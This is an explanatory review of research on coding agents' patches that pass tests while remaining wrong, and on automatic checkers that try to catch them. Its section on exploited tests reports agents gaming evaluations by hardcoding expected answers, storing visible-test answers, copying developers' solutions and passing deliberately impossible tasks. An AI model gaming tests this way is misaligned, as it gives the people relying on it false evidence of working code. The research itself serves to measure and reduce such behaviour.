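Revising a patch until it passes a test can either fix it or only hide its fault. In an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, revision solved a few more tasks but produced a larger number of patches that passed the agent's own test and failed the hidden tests. Training against tests has a similar problem because it rewards wrong patches that pass. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much those rewards matter.

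### Revising a patch to pass a generated test

Many coding agents write their own test for a reported bug and revise the patch until the test passes. If the model has misread the report, it may build the same mistake into both the patch and the test.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, tested refinement against generated tests on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they took a patch from Agentless and a test from e-Otter++, a tool that writes tests from bug reports, both using the same model. The test was supposed to fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. If it didn't, the model looked at the code, the test and the output of both runs, decided whether the code or the test was at fault, and rewrote the faulty one. This could repeat up to 15 times. They then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the patches that passed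 the generated test.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated test | Also passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 179 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 187 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 118 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 127 | 71 (35.9%) |

For each model, revision added 22 patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. This failure rate of about 60% is far higher than for the first patches, but the comparison is unfair. The revised patches all come from tasks where the first attempt failed its test, and those tasks are probably harder.

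The number of solved tasks rose slightly, by a net five. Eight of Claude's revised patches passed the hidden tests, but one of them replaced a patch that would also have passed, and revision broke two other patches that would have passed. At least 12 of Claude's 14 failures therefore replaced patches that had also failed the hidden tests. However, the earlier patches had failed the generated test too, which would have warned a developer, while the revised ones passed it.

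One of the failures is a patch for django-12308. Django's administration pages displayed read-only JSON data in Python's format, as `{'foo': 'bar'}` instead of `{"foo": "bar"}`. The first patch failed the generated test, which checked one such value. The revised patch converted that value correctly but displayed the placeholder for an empty field when a value could not be converted to JSON. The hidden test includes such a value and passes only if Django shows it in Python's format.

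Ahmed and colleagues did not check whether the patch or the tests caused each failure, so the percentages are not exact rates of incorrect patches.

### Hiding the test from the model

Hiding the test from a model should make it harder for the model to write a patch that fits only that test. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the revisions with less information. In one version, they hid the test but still pointed the model to relevant lines and functions. In the other, they told the model only that the test had not given the desired result.

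| Model | What the model saw | Patches that newly passed | Solved | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and pointers | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pointers only | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Result only | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | Test and pointers | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Pointers only | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | Result only | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Showing agents only the result reduced both the number of bad patches that passed and the number of tasks solved. The share of newly passing patches that failed the hidden tests fell from 64% to 57% for Claude and rose from 59% to 69% for GPT-4o, but there were too few patches to conclude much from either change.

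In the opposite setup, the models received the developers' own tests for the issue. Of the patches that passed those tests, 13 of Claude's 223 and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 broke something that other existing tests check. A better test for the bug helps, but a model can still pass it and damage nearby code.

### How much an agent's own tests reveal

Newer models differ widely in how often they write tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files in 83.6% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 2.4%, yet they solved similar shares of the tasks, 74.4% and 71.8%.

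Chen and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 to write tests. It did so in nearly every task and again solved 359 of 500, solving 27 tasks it had failed before and failing 27 it had solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to create test files, the models solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the study could have missed a moderate loss. Agents told not to create test files could still run the project's tests or try out code without saving a test file.

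Many of the test files did little testing. For each of the five models that wrote enough test files to analyze, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. An agent that prints a result has to judge for itself whether the result is right, and it may repeat the misreading that produced the patch.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, looked more directly at whether code that passes an agent's own tests works. They had ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build software features in stages from written specifications. The agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages.

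Agents failed partly because they built on their own earlier mistakes. But in 239 stages, the agent had not failed the previous stage, checked every stated criterion, passed its own tests, and still failed the hidden ones. Faulty logic or a misread specification explained 54.4% of these cases. To see whether the hidden tests were unfair, the first author examined 60 such failures. The agents had tested for the wrong result, even though the specifications stated the right one in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

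These stages add features rather than fix bugs, and they are larger than most SWE-bench tasks, so the failure rates may not apply to ordinary repairs.

### Training with tests as the reward

Revision changes one patch, but training changes how the model writes all its later ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and earns a reward for each success. For coding agents, the reward is usually 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. In its simplest form, it gives each attempt a score called an advantage:

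**advantage = reward for the attempt − average reward for the group**

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. A wrong patch that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

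False rejections distort this score too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the data-analysis library pandas in which the issue asks for a deprecation warning without giving its wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because they worded it differently, so training rewarded the model for guessing the sentence.

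### The SWE-Gym audit

The pandas task comes from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of both kinds of error in it. To measure false acceptance, they had Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, attempt each of 512 tasks eight times, and collected 1,854 different patches that passed.

Zhang and colleagues had two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, label each patch without seeing the reference patch or the hidden tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models called it incorrect and running a counterexample confirmed the fault. The original code and the reference patch had to give the same output on the counterexample, while the agent's patch gave a different one. This shows that the agent changed existing behavior that the developers had left alone.

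| Verdict | Share of the 1,854 patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with a counterexample | 26.1% |
| Undetermined | 37.3% |
| Both models called it correct | 36.6% |

The rule misses patches that fix only part of the bug, because the original code and the reference patch behave differently on the part left unfixed. The undetermined group includes 172 patches that both models classified as incorrect but that had no working counterexample. Counting them as wrong would raise the share of wrong patches to 35.4%.

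Two of the researchers checked a sample of the verdicts by hand, without seeing the models' labels or using AI. Of 15 patches that the audit had counted as wrong, one researcher agreed on 10 and the other on 12. Each also rejected one of 15 patches that both models had called correct. If the same proportions held for all the patches, between 17% and 21% would be confirmed as wrong, but 15 patches are too few for a precise correction. The sample suggests that counterexamples sometimes expose differences that a person would accept.

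A small model wrote these patches, so the 26.1% is consistent with the lower rates found for stronger agents on SWE-bench Verified. It describes the rewards such a model would receive at the start of training.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 300 passing patches that the model wrote during training, and 29.0% were wrong by the same rule. The increase from 26.1% could be due to chance, so this experiment gives no clear evidence that training on imperfect tests made wrong patches more or less common among those that passed.

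### Which errors mattered in training

The audit also found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had a test that could reject a correct fix. As evidence, the auditing models wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. In the human check, both people agreed that 33 of 45 disputed assertions required something that neither the issue nor the repository specified.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on three different sets of 512 tasks. The first set contained the original tasks. For the second, they replaced tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, or in a few cases added the missing requirement to the issue, while keeping the overall difficulty about the same. The third set was the second plus tests built from the counterexamples. They trained on each set three times with different random seeds and tested the models on tasks from repositories that were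 not in the training data.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Audited for false rejections | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original ones. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged across the two benchmarks, all three audited runs gained more than any original run. The audit replaced tasks as well as removing bad tests, so some of the gain may come from the replacement tasks.

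Training with extra tests meant to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference. The tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. On the tasks they covered, the model's average reward fell by about 13 points. It fell by about as much when the researchers ran the tests on patches from a model that had never trained with them, so the drop is not evidence that the tests changed what the model learned. Training with the tests raised the rate of passing them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points in the two runs compared.

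A model could also have written fewer wrong patches without scoring any higher on the held-out benchmarks, because those benchmarks accept some wrong patches too.

### Can false acceptances stall training?

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found much worse effects in a simpler setting. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker whose errors they controlled. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the checker always rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

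Consistent false acceptances did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 nearly every answer earned a reward. With equal rewards in each group, the advantages were zero, and learning stalled below the level reached with an accurate checker. In another test, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models began writing Python-like code with invented results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes would follow.

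The wrong patches in SWE-Gym never became dominant in this way. This may be because they contained many unrelated faults, whereas the arithmetic models could earn a reward every time with one easily learned behavior. Zhang and colleagues' runs also lasted only 80 training steps, and a longer run might give the model time to learn such a behavior.

There is also evidence that stronger tests can help with real code. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 17,861 training tasks and found that in 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone earned the full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks, then trained a four-billion-parameter model twice on 4,889 of them, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

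The model trained with stronger tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every point of comparison. After 200 training steps, it solved 59.1% of the tasks, more than the model trained with weaker tests solved at any point in its first 350 steps. It appeared to master fewer of its training tasks because it wasn't rewarded for patches that passed only the weaker tests.

The SWE-Gym experiment did only one run of each kind, while Zhang and colleagues did three. But the two results are compatible. In the *Arctic-SWE* comparison, every task had tests known to accept a wrong patch, and the researchers strengthened all of them. The extra tests in the SWE-Gym experiment covered just over a quarter of the tasks and missed most of the wrong patches, so they changed far fewer rewards.

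### Honest mistakes and exploited tests

Most of the wrong patches described so far could be honest mistakes. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives a clear example from django-13516, a patch that a model could easily produce by misunderstanding the request. Programs call `flush()` to send waiting output immediately, but in one Django class the call had no effect. A coding model made the class flush after every write and left `flush()` itself broken. The test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks whether any flush took place, so the writes alone were enough to pass it. The patch also caused errors with output objects that support writing but not flushing.

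In other cases, an agent games the tests. It may write code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs without solving the general problem, or it may interfere with the evaluation. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) classes this as a special kind of false acceptance, which depends on what the agent did to pass as well as on gaps in the tests. Researchers often can't tell from a wrong patch alone whether the agent gamed the tests, so they also look at the record of its actions.

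The Qwen researchers reviewed such records from training and flagged 30% of one model's attempts for fitting the patch too closely to tests it could see. The flagged attempts passed the final tests less often than average (51.6% compared with 60.0%). After the researchers screened out poor tasks and began monitoring the agent's behavior, the share of benchmark tasks that the model passed by exploiting the evaluation fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

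*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a specification and visible tests for each of 30 large programs, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but some programs had features that worked separately and failed together, which can happen in honest work. Other programs stored the answers to the visible tests.

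*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the ambiguity by changing tests so that they contradicted the written task. The agents were told to follow the task, so any pass broke the rules. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of another, but only 2.9% of a set of short programming problems. These rates apply when a model has no honest way to pass, so they don't show how often it games tests in normal work.

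When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average rate of passing impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%, while success on the ordinary versions rose from 80% to 83%. Letting agents stop and report a faulty task considerably reduced the pass rate on impossible tasks for some models, including GPT-5, whose rate fell from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero but also lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks.

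Rates for newer models have both risen and fallen sharply. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) reviewed successful runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro and counted a violation only when the record showed that the agent had deliberately exploited the evaluation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
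| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts if any of the model's successful attempts involved a violation, and the test conditions were not the same for every model, so the figures allow only a rough comparison of the models. They also do not measure how often patches are wrong. Many of the violations consisted of finding the developers' solution, and a copied solution can be correct. GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed violations here, but in the *FeatureArc* experiment it failed the hidden tests in 45.5% of the stages it finished with its own tests passing.

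## Can extra tests and automatic checkers catch wrong patches without rejecting correct ones?

In one large study, tests generated from the developers' fix caught 72% of the overfitting patches and wrongly rejected about 2% of the correct ones. Such tests can evaluate patches in a benchmark, but they can't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Checkers that don't need the developers' fix have either missed most of the wrong patches or rejected many correct ones in tests on realistic sets of patches.

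### Tests generated from the reference patch

DiffTGen uses the test generator EvoSuite to find inputs for which a patched program and the developers' version return different values. A person or some other oracle then decides whether the difference is a fault. DiffTGen exposed 39 of 79 suspect patches.

Random testing with ground truth leaves out that last step and treats the developers' version as always right. Ye and colleagues used EvoSuite and Randoop to create tests by running the developers' fixed program on random inputs and recording what it did. They rejected any generated patch that failed at least one test. Because the tests come from the fixed program, they avoid UnsatGuided's problem of tests that require the buggy output. A test fails if the patched program returns a different value, takes too long, or raises an exception where the developers' version does not. It also fails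 if an expected exception is missing, has a different type, or comes from a different function.

Ye and colleagues ran about 4.5 million of these tests on their 638 patches from 14 repair tools.

| Earlier researchers' label | Patches | Failed a generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 381 | 274 (72%) |
| Correct | 257 | 16 (6%) |

In ten of the 16 disagreements, the tests correctly showed that the earlier researchers had mislabeled the patches. The other six were false alarms. Three came from inputs the program was never meant to accept, and three from optimizations or flaws in the developers' own patches.

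DiffTGen caught only 143 of the same 381 overfitting patches. Ye and colleagues think this is partly because DiffTGen compares returned values and ignores differences in exceptions. Wu and colleagues point out that the two methods also had different time limits and chose different code to test, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered. The same caution applies to Le and colleagues' study, in which generated tests caught only a third of the patches that developers had rejected.

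Generating the tests took over 87% of the computing time, but researchers can share them. Tests that another group had already generated from the same fixed programs caught 219 of the 381 overfitting patches. Anyone evaluating a new repair tool on these bugs could therefore reuse existing tests and screen its patches in much less computing time. A patch that passes may still be wrong, since 107 of the overfitting patches passed every test.

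*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) uses the reference patch without generating new tests. It runs the existing tests on the buggy program, the developers' version and the generated patch, and looks for invariants, properties that hold in every run. An invariant shared by the buggy program and the developers' version probably describes behavior that a patch should keep. One found only in the buggy program may describe the bug.

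In Math-84, for example, an optimization routine could loop forever. Kali's patch stopped the loop after one pass, before the routine had done its work. The counter of passes increases by varying amounts in both the buggy program and the developers' version, but always by exactly one with Kali's patch. This difference exposes the fault even though the tests pass. If the invariants do not settle a case, Invalidator uses a classifier trained on labeled patches. In its developers' evaluation, Invalidator caught 79% of the overfitting patches, and 97% of the patches it rejected were overfitting.

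### Comparing runs before and after a patch

Without a reference patch, a checker needs some other clue to the right behavior. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses how much a patch changes the program's behavior. A correct patch should change the runs of passing tests very little, because they cover behavior that already works, and change the runs of failing tests a lot, because they trigger the bug. The paper's method, PATCH-SIM, records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch and measures how much the two sequences differ.

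PATCH-SIM catches, for example, jKali's incorrect patch for Chart-15, a crash when JFreeChart draws a pie chart that has no data. The patch makes the drawing method return immediately, so it never draws anything. It passes the tests because they check only that drawing raises no exception. PATCH-SIM rejects it because a passing test that used to execute the whole drawing method now executes almost none of it.

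The existing tests are not always enough to expose a wrong patch. In Lang-39, a method that replaces pieces of text crashed if one of the pieces was missing. Nopol's patch decides whether to skip the main loop based on an unrelated setting called `repeat`. Because `repeat` is true in all the passing tests and false in all the failing ones, the passing runs barely change and the failing runs change a lot, just as they would with a correct patch.

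Xiong and colleagues therefore generate new inputs and guess from the buggy program's run whether each one triggers the bug. Under this second rule, called TEST-SIM, an input counts as passing if its run resembles that of a passing test. An input with `repeat` set to false and no missing text would finish the loop normally in the buggy program, so it counts as passing. Nopol's patch skips the loop for that input, and this large change in behavior reveals that the patch is wrong.

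The combined method rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches from five repair tools and none of the 29 correct ones. In the same paper, the method also rejected 16 of 194 fixes written by developers (8.2%), as Wu and colleagues note. A checker that rejects 8.2% of correct patches would still accept 29 in a row about one time in 12, so the result on the 29 generated patches is weak evidence that the method doesn't reject correct patches.

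The assumption fails for some of the developers' fixes, because a correct fix can change the path that a passing test takes. For example, the Commons Math fix described earlier stops the program from raising an error when a product is exactly zero. Some passing tests went through the error branch before the fix but not after it, so PATCH-SIM rejects the correct patch.

Losing a correct patch matters most when the bug has no other correct patch. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that counted how often ten repair tools ranked a correct patch first for a bug. The count was 176 without filtering. PATCH-SIM reduced it to 127, and a newer filter called PRISM raised it to 185.

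### Checking for crashes

Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches for C programs (75%). It relies on the fact that a new crash or memory error is almost always wrong, whatever the program is for, so it cannot detect a patch that returns the wrong answer without causing either. It can also reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues mention a valid patch that Opad would reject because the patch lets the program run far enough to reach an unrelated bug.

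Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, adapted Opad to Java by generating tests from the buggy program and rejecting any patch that made one of them crash or raise an exception. This version caught only 12% to 19% of the wrong patches, depending on the test generator and the set of bugs. The 75% rate in C may be higher partly because many of the C patches deleted code.

The Java version also rejected 111 of 796 fixes written by developers when it used EvoSuite's tests, and 167 when it used Randoop's. In one case, a test called a method for formatting binary numbers with invalid settings. The buggy program and the developers' version raised different kinds of exceptions, so the test failed even though the fix was correct.

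### Learned classifiers and language-model judges

Other checkers analyze the code without running it. Some look for a fixed list of suspicious edits, such as deleting an `if` statement or adding an early `return`. Others measure how much a patch changes the program, on the assumption that a correct patch changes it less than a wrong one does. That measurement depends on how the patch is written. Changing an `if` condition to `false` has the same effect as deleting the block under it, but Yang and colleagues found that similarity measures score the two versions very differently.

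Classifiers learn clues to a patch's correctness from patches labeled correct or incorrect. ODS calculates 202 hand-designed features of each patch, such as what kinds of variable it uses, and feeds them to a set of decision trees. Newer classifiers use language models to turn code into lists of numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers.

In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, an older language model originally trained on ordinary text, to tell correct patches from wrong ones. They first rewrote hundreds of thousands of pieces of code without changing what the code does, such as by turning one kind of loop into another, and trained the model to represent both versions with similar numbers. They then trained it on patches labeled correct or wrong. It classified 88.35% of 2,274 patches correctly, 6.3 percentage points more than the best previous classifier.

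*Predicting Patch Correctness Based on the Similarity of Failing Test Cases* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents BATS, a tool that does not need labeled wrong patches. BATS looks for past bugs whose failing tests resemble those of the current bug and accepts a patch that resembles the fixes for those bugs. Depending on the settings, it scored a correct patch higher than a wrong one 56% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It cannot judge a patch if it finds no similar test.

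A language model can also judge a patch directly. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) compared one such judge, LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses the seven-billion-parameter model StarCoder, with four other checkers. They used two sets of patches for Defects4J bugs, one from ten older repair tools, each with the same time limit, and one from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained to repair code. The table shows three of the checkers.

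| Checker | Older tools: correct accepted | Older tools: wrong rejected | RepairLLaMA: correct accepted | RepairLLaMA: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 45% | 87% | 37% | 77% |
| Invalidator | 92% | 35% | 89% | 12% |
| A score for how natural the code looks | 54% | 49% | 79% | 23% |

If a checker guesses at random, the percentage of wrong patches it rejects and the percentage of correct patches it accepts add up to 100 on average, however strict it is. On the older tools' patches, this sum is 132 for LLM4PatchCorrect, 127 for Invalidator and 103 for the naturalness score. On RepairLLaMA's patches, it drops to 114 for LLM4PatchCorrect and about 101 for the other two. Williams and colleagues found that none of the five checkers was clearly better than chance on RepairLLaMA's patches by a measure that accounts for both kinds of error.

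Invalidator did much worse in this study than in its creators' evaluation. Williams and colleagues set out to test only checkers that don't need the patch written by the program's developers, but Invalidator's design assumes that patch is available. If they supplied it, the result overstates how well the tool would work on a bug that hasn't been fixed yet.

StarCoder is far weaker than current models, so these results do not show how well a newer model would judge patches. The studies of newer judges described earlier had mixed results. For example, Google's filter raised the share of acceptable patches but discarded most of the good ones.

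### How checkers weaken on new patches

Most repair tools stop at the first plausible patch they find, so collections built from their output contain only a small part of the patches that could pass the tests. Yang and colleagues used PraPR, a tool fast enough to try all the single-line edits on its list, and kept every patch that passed. This gave 1,988 plausible patches for the Defects4J bugs. Two people labeled each patch independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 83 patches correct and 1,905 overfitting.

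The next table compares checkers on 902 patches that an earlier study collected from 21 tools other than PraPR, and on the 1,311 PraPR patches for the older version of Defects4J. Some rows omit a few patches that a checker could not process, and PATCH-SIM handled only 503 of the PraPR patches.

| Checker | Wrong rejected, earlier patches | Wrong rejected, PraPR patches | Correct rejected, earlier patches | Correct rejected, PraPR patches |
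|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 95% | 82% | 27% | 70% |
| PATCH-SIM | 39% | 43% | 22% | 30% (3 of 10) |
| Opad with EvoSuite | 14% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Opad with Randoop | 10% | 19% | 0% | 26% |
| List of suspicious edits | 33% | 14% | 15% | 21% |

ODS was affected most because PraPR typically replaces one variable or method call with another of the same type, which leaves most of the features that ODS uses unchanged. For one chart bug, PraPR produced 103 patches, two of them correct, and ODS accepted 23. Eleven of those 23 only replaced the call to the method that calculates the left margin with a call to a different method. ODS also rejected more than 40% of the developers' own fixes.

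Yang and colleagues also tested how well several measures rank the patches for each bug. The lists averaged 9.6 patches, and random order would have put the first correct patch at about position 5.3 or better. Ranking by similarity to the buggy code did worse than random order, putting it at 6.3 to 7.2 on average. Ranking by a language model's estimate of how natural the code looks did better, with an average of 4.1.

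The labels may make the PraPR patches look worse than they are. Yang and colleagues used the equivalence rules published by Liu and colleagues, but they labeled every patch that did not meet those rules as overfitting, which Liu and colleagues had not done.

### What precision means when most patches are wrong

Yang and colleagues define precision as the share of rejected patches that are wrong. In their full set of 1,988 patches, 95.8% are wrong, so a checker that rejected patches at random would have about 95.8% precision. The table compares three checkers with this baseline.

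| Checker | Wrong patches rejected (of 1,905) | Correct patches rejected (of 83) | Precision | Correct share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | n/a | 4.2% |
| Opad with EvoSuite | 267 | 2 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| Opad with Randoop | 346 | 15 | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| List of suspicious edits | 361 | 28 | 92.8% | 3.4% |

Opad with Randoop rejected 18% of the wrong patches and 18% of the correct ones, so it could not tell them apart, despite its precision of 95.8%. The list of suspicious edits was worse than random. Opad with EvoSuite was better than random, but it rejected so few patches that only about one in 21 of those it accepted would be correct. To make half of the accepted patches correct without losing any of the 83 correct ones, a checker would have to reject 96% of the wrong patches.

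Other studies define precision as the share of accepted patches that are correct, which depends even more on the mix of correct and incorrect patches in the test set. ComPass has a precision of 87.5% by that definition, but nearly half of its 2,274 test patches are correct. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) describes a set of the same size, with 1,169 overfitting and 1,105 correct patches, whose creators added developers' fixes to balance the two groups. *CL4SE* (2026), a software-engineering benchmark, uses a set with the same counts.

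ComPass's published scores imply that it accepts about 89% of correct patches and 12% of wrong ones. If those rates held for the PraPR patches, it would accept about 74 correct patches and 228 wrong ones. Its precision would fall from 87.5% to about 24% because a much larger share of the PraPR patches are wrong.

Of the earlier patches that ODS accepted, 84% were correct, compared with 6% of the PraPR patches it accepted for the older bugs. If its error rates had stayed the same, the higher proportion of wrong patches would have lowered the figure to about 34%. The rest of the drop came from ODS's higher error rates.

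Most passing patches from coding agents are correct, so a checker can reject more correct patches than wrong ones. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 passing patches are wrong, close to the estimate by Wang and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified. A checker with PATCH-SIM's original rejection rates, 56% for wrong patches and 8.2% for correct ones, would reject 62 wrong patches and 73 correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are wrong would still fall from 11% to about 6%.

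### Comparison with picking patches at random

A developer who has only a few patches to look at may not need a checker. In *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair* (2024), Petke and colleagues ran ten repair tools on Defects4J under the same conditions. According to Williams and colleagues, when a tool patched a bug within three hours, it typically produced two different patches for it, though the mean was 6.7. Petke and colleagues therefore proposed a simple baseline in which the developer reads patches in random order until they find a correct one.

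If a bug has N patches, of which K are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch among the first n is:

**1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)**

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n patches from N. With ten patches, two of them correct, a developer has to read six to have at least an 85% chance of finding a correct one, and eight to have at least a 95% chance.

Williams and colleagues compared their five checkers with this random-order baseline on the 45 bugs for which the older tools had produced a correct patch. At the 95% level, random order matched or beat each checker on most bugs, from 71% of them for the naturalness score to 96% for the checker FIXCHECK.

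The comparison puts checkers at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues score a checker by the number of wrong patches it accepts plus one, which assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch first. For random order, they allow a 5% or 15% chance of failure. A checker that accepts everything gives the developer the same patches as no checker, but with the ten patches above it would score nine, which is worse than the eight or six for random order. A fairer test would put the accepted patches in random order too.

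A more serious problem, however the results are counted, is that a checker can reject every correct patch for a bug. LLM4PatchCorrect did this for 21 of the 45 bugs, which would have left a developer who trusted it with no correct patch. All the patches were correct for 16 of the bugs, but for 13 of those, at least one checker rejected every patch. By contrast, for more than half of the 45 bugs, reading three random patches was enough for an 85% chance of finding a correct one.

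The slower checkers are also hard to justify when there are so few patches to read. Invalidator took about three minutes to check each patch from the older tools and more than five minutes for each patch from RepairLLaMA, while LLM4PatchCorrect took eight to ten seconds per patch.

### Filtering agents' patches with generated tests

The most common automatic check for a coding agent is a test that a language model writes from the bug report. SWT-Bench (2024) measures how often models write a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the buggy program and passes after the reference patch.

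SWT-Bench also used the tests to filter generated fixes, with a precision of 47.8% and a recall of 20%, according to Wu and colleagues. Slightly less than half of the fixes that survived the filter also passed the benchmark's own tests, and the filter discarded four-fifths of the fixes that would have passed.

The filter can discard a good fix when the test depends on a detail that the bug report does not require. Researchers who used SWE-ABS to strengthen the benchmark's tests had to correct tests for 53 tasks because of this problem. A test that fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference patch may still have this fault, because its writer has checked it against only one correct version.

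### Sorting many patches for the same bug

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, evaluated generated tests against many patches per task. They took 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages, and collected 82,579 patches by models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-6 Astra. They removed near-duplicates, and an average task had 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. Twelve combinations of model and coding agent then wrote tests for each task.

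The table shows the results for three of them. The last column is the share of tasks on which the tests recognized the reference fix, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one.

| Model | Reference fix recognized | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Every patch sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 50.20% | 88.57% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 62.19% | 83.74% | 7.92% |
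| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 66.76% | 85.91% | 7.11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the two Claude models in the last column is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between its 59.29% and 9.21% is too large to be.

The tests must give the right result on two versions of the program to recognize the reference fix. To count in the last column, they must also classify about 133 more patches without a mistake. If their errors were independent, tests that classified each patch correctly 99% of the time would get all 133 right on only about a quarter of the tasks. The 9.21% therefore depends on how many patches Lu and colleagues collected, and adding more could lower it but not raise it.

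The number of patches is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also misjudged many patches. They rejected half of the correct patches on average. They rejected every wrong patch on 47.66% of the tasks and accepted every correct one on 28.59%, but often not on the same tasks. Tests can do one of these without being able to tell correct patches from wrong ones, since tests that always fail would reject every wrong patch and tests that check very little would accept every correct one.

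The balance between the two errors also varied with the source of the tasks. On the tasks in several languages, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 79% of correct patches and rejected 83% of wrong ones. On DeepSWE's tasks, they accepted only 34% of correct patches but rejected 97% of wrong ones.

Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. Lu and colleagues labeled a patch correct if it passed the official tests for its task, so faults in those tests could make the labels wrong. They tried to limit this by having a language model review the official tests and drop weak or overly specific ones, then checking the results by hand.

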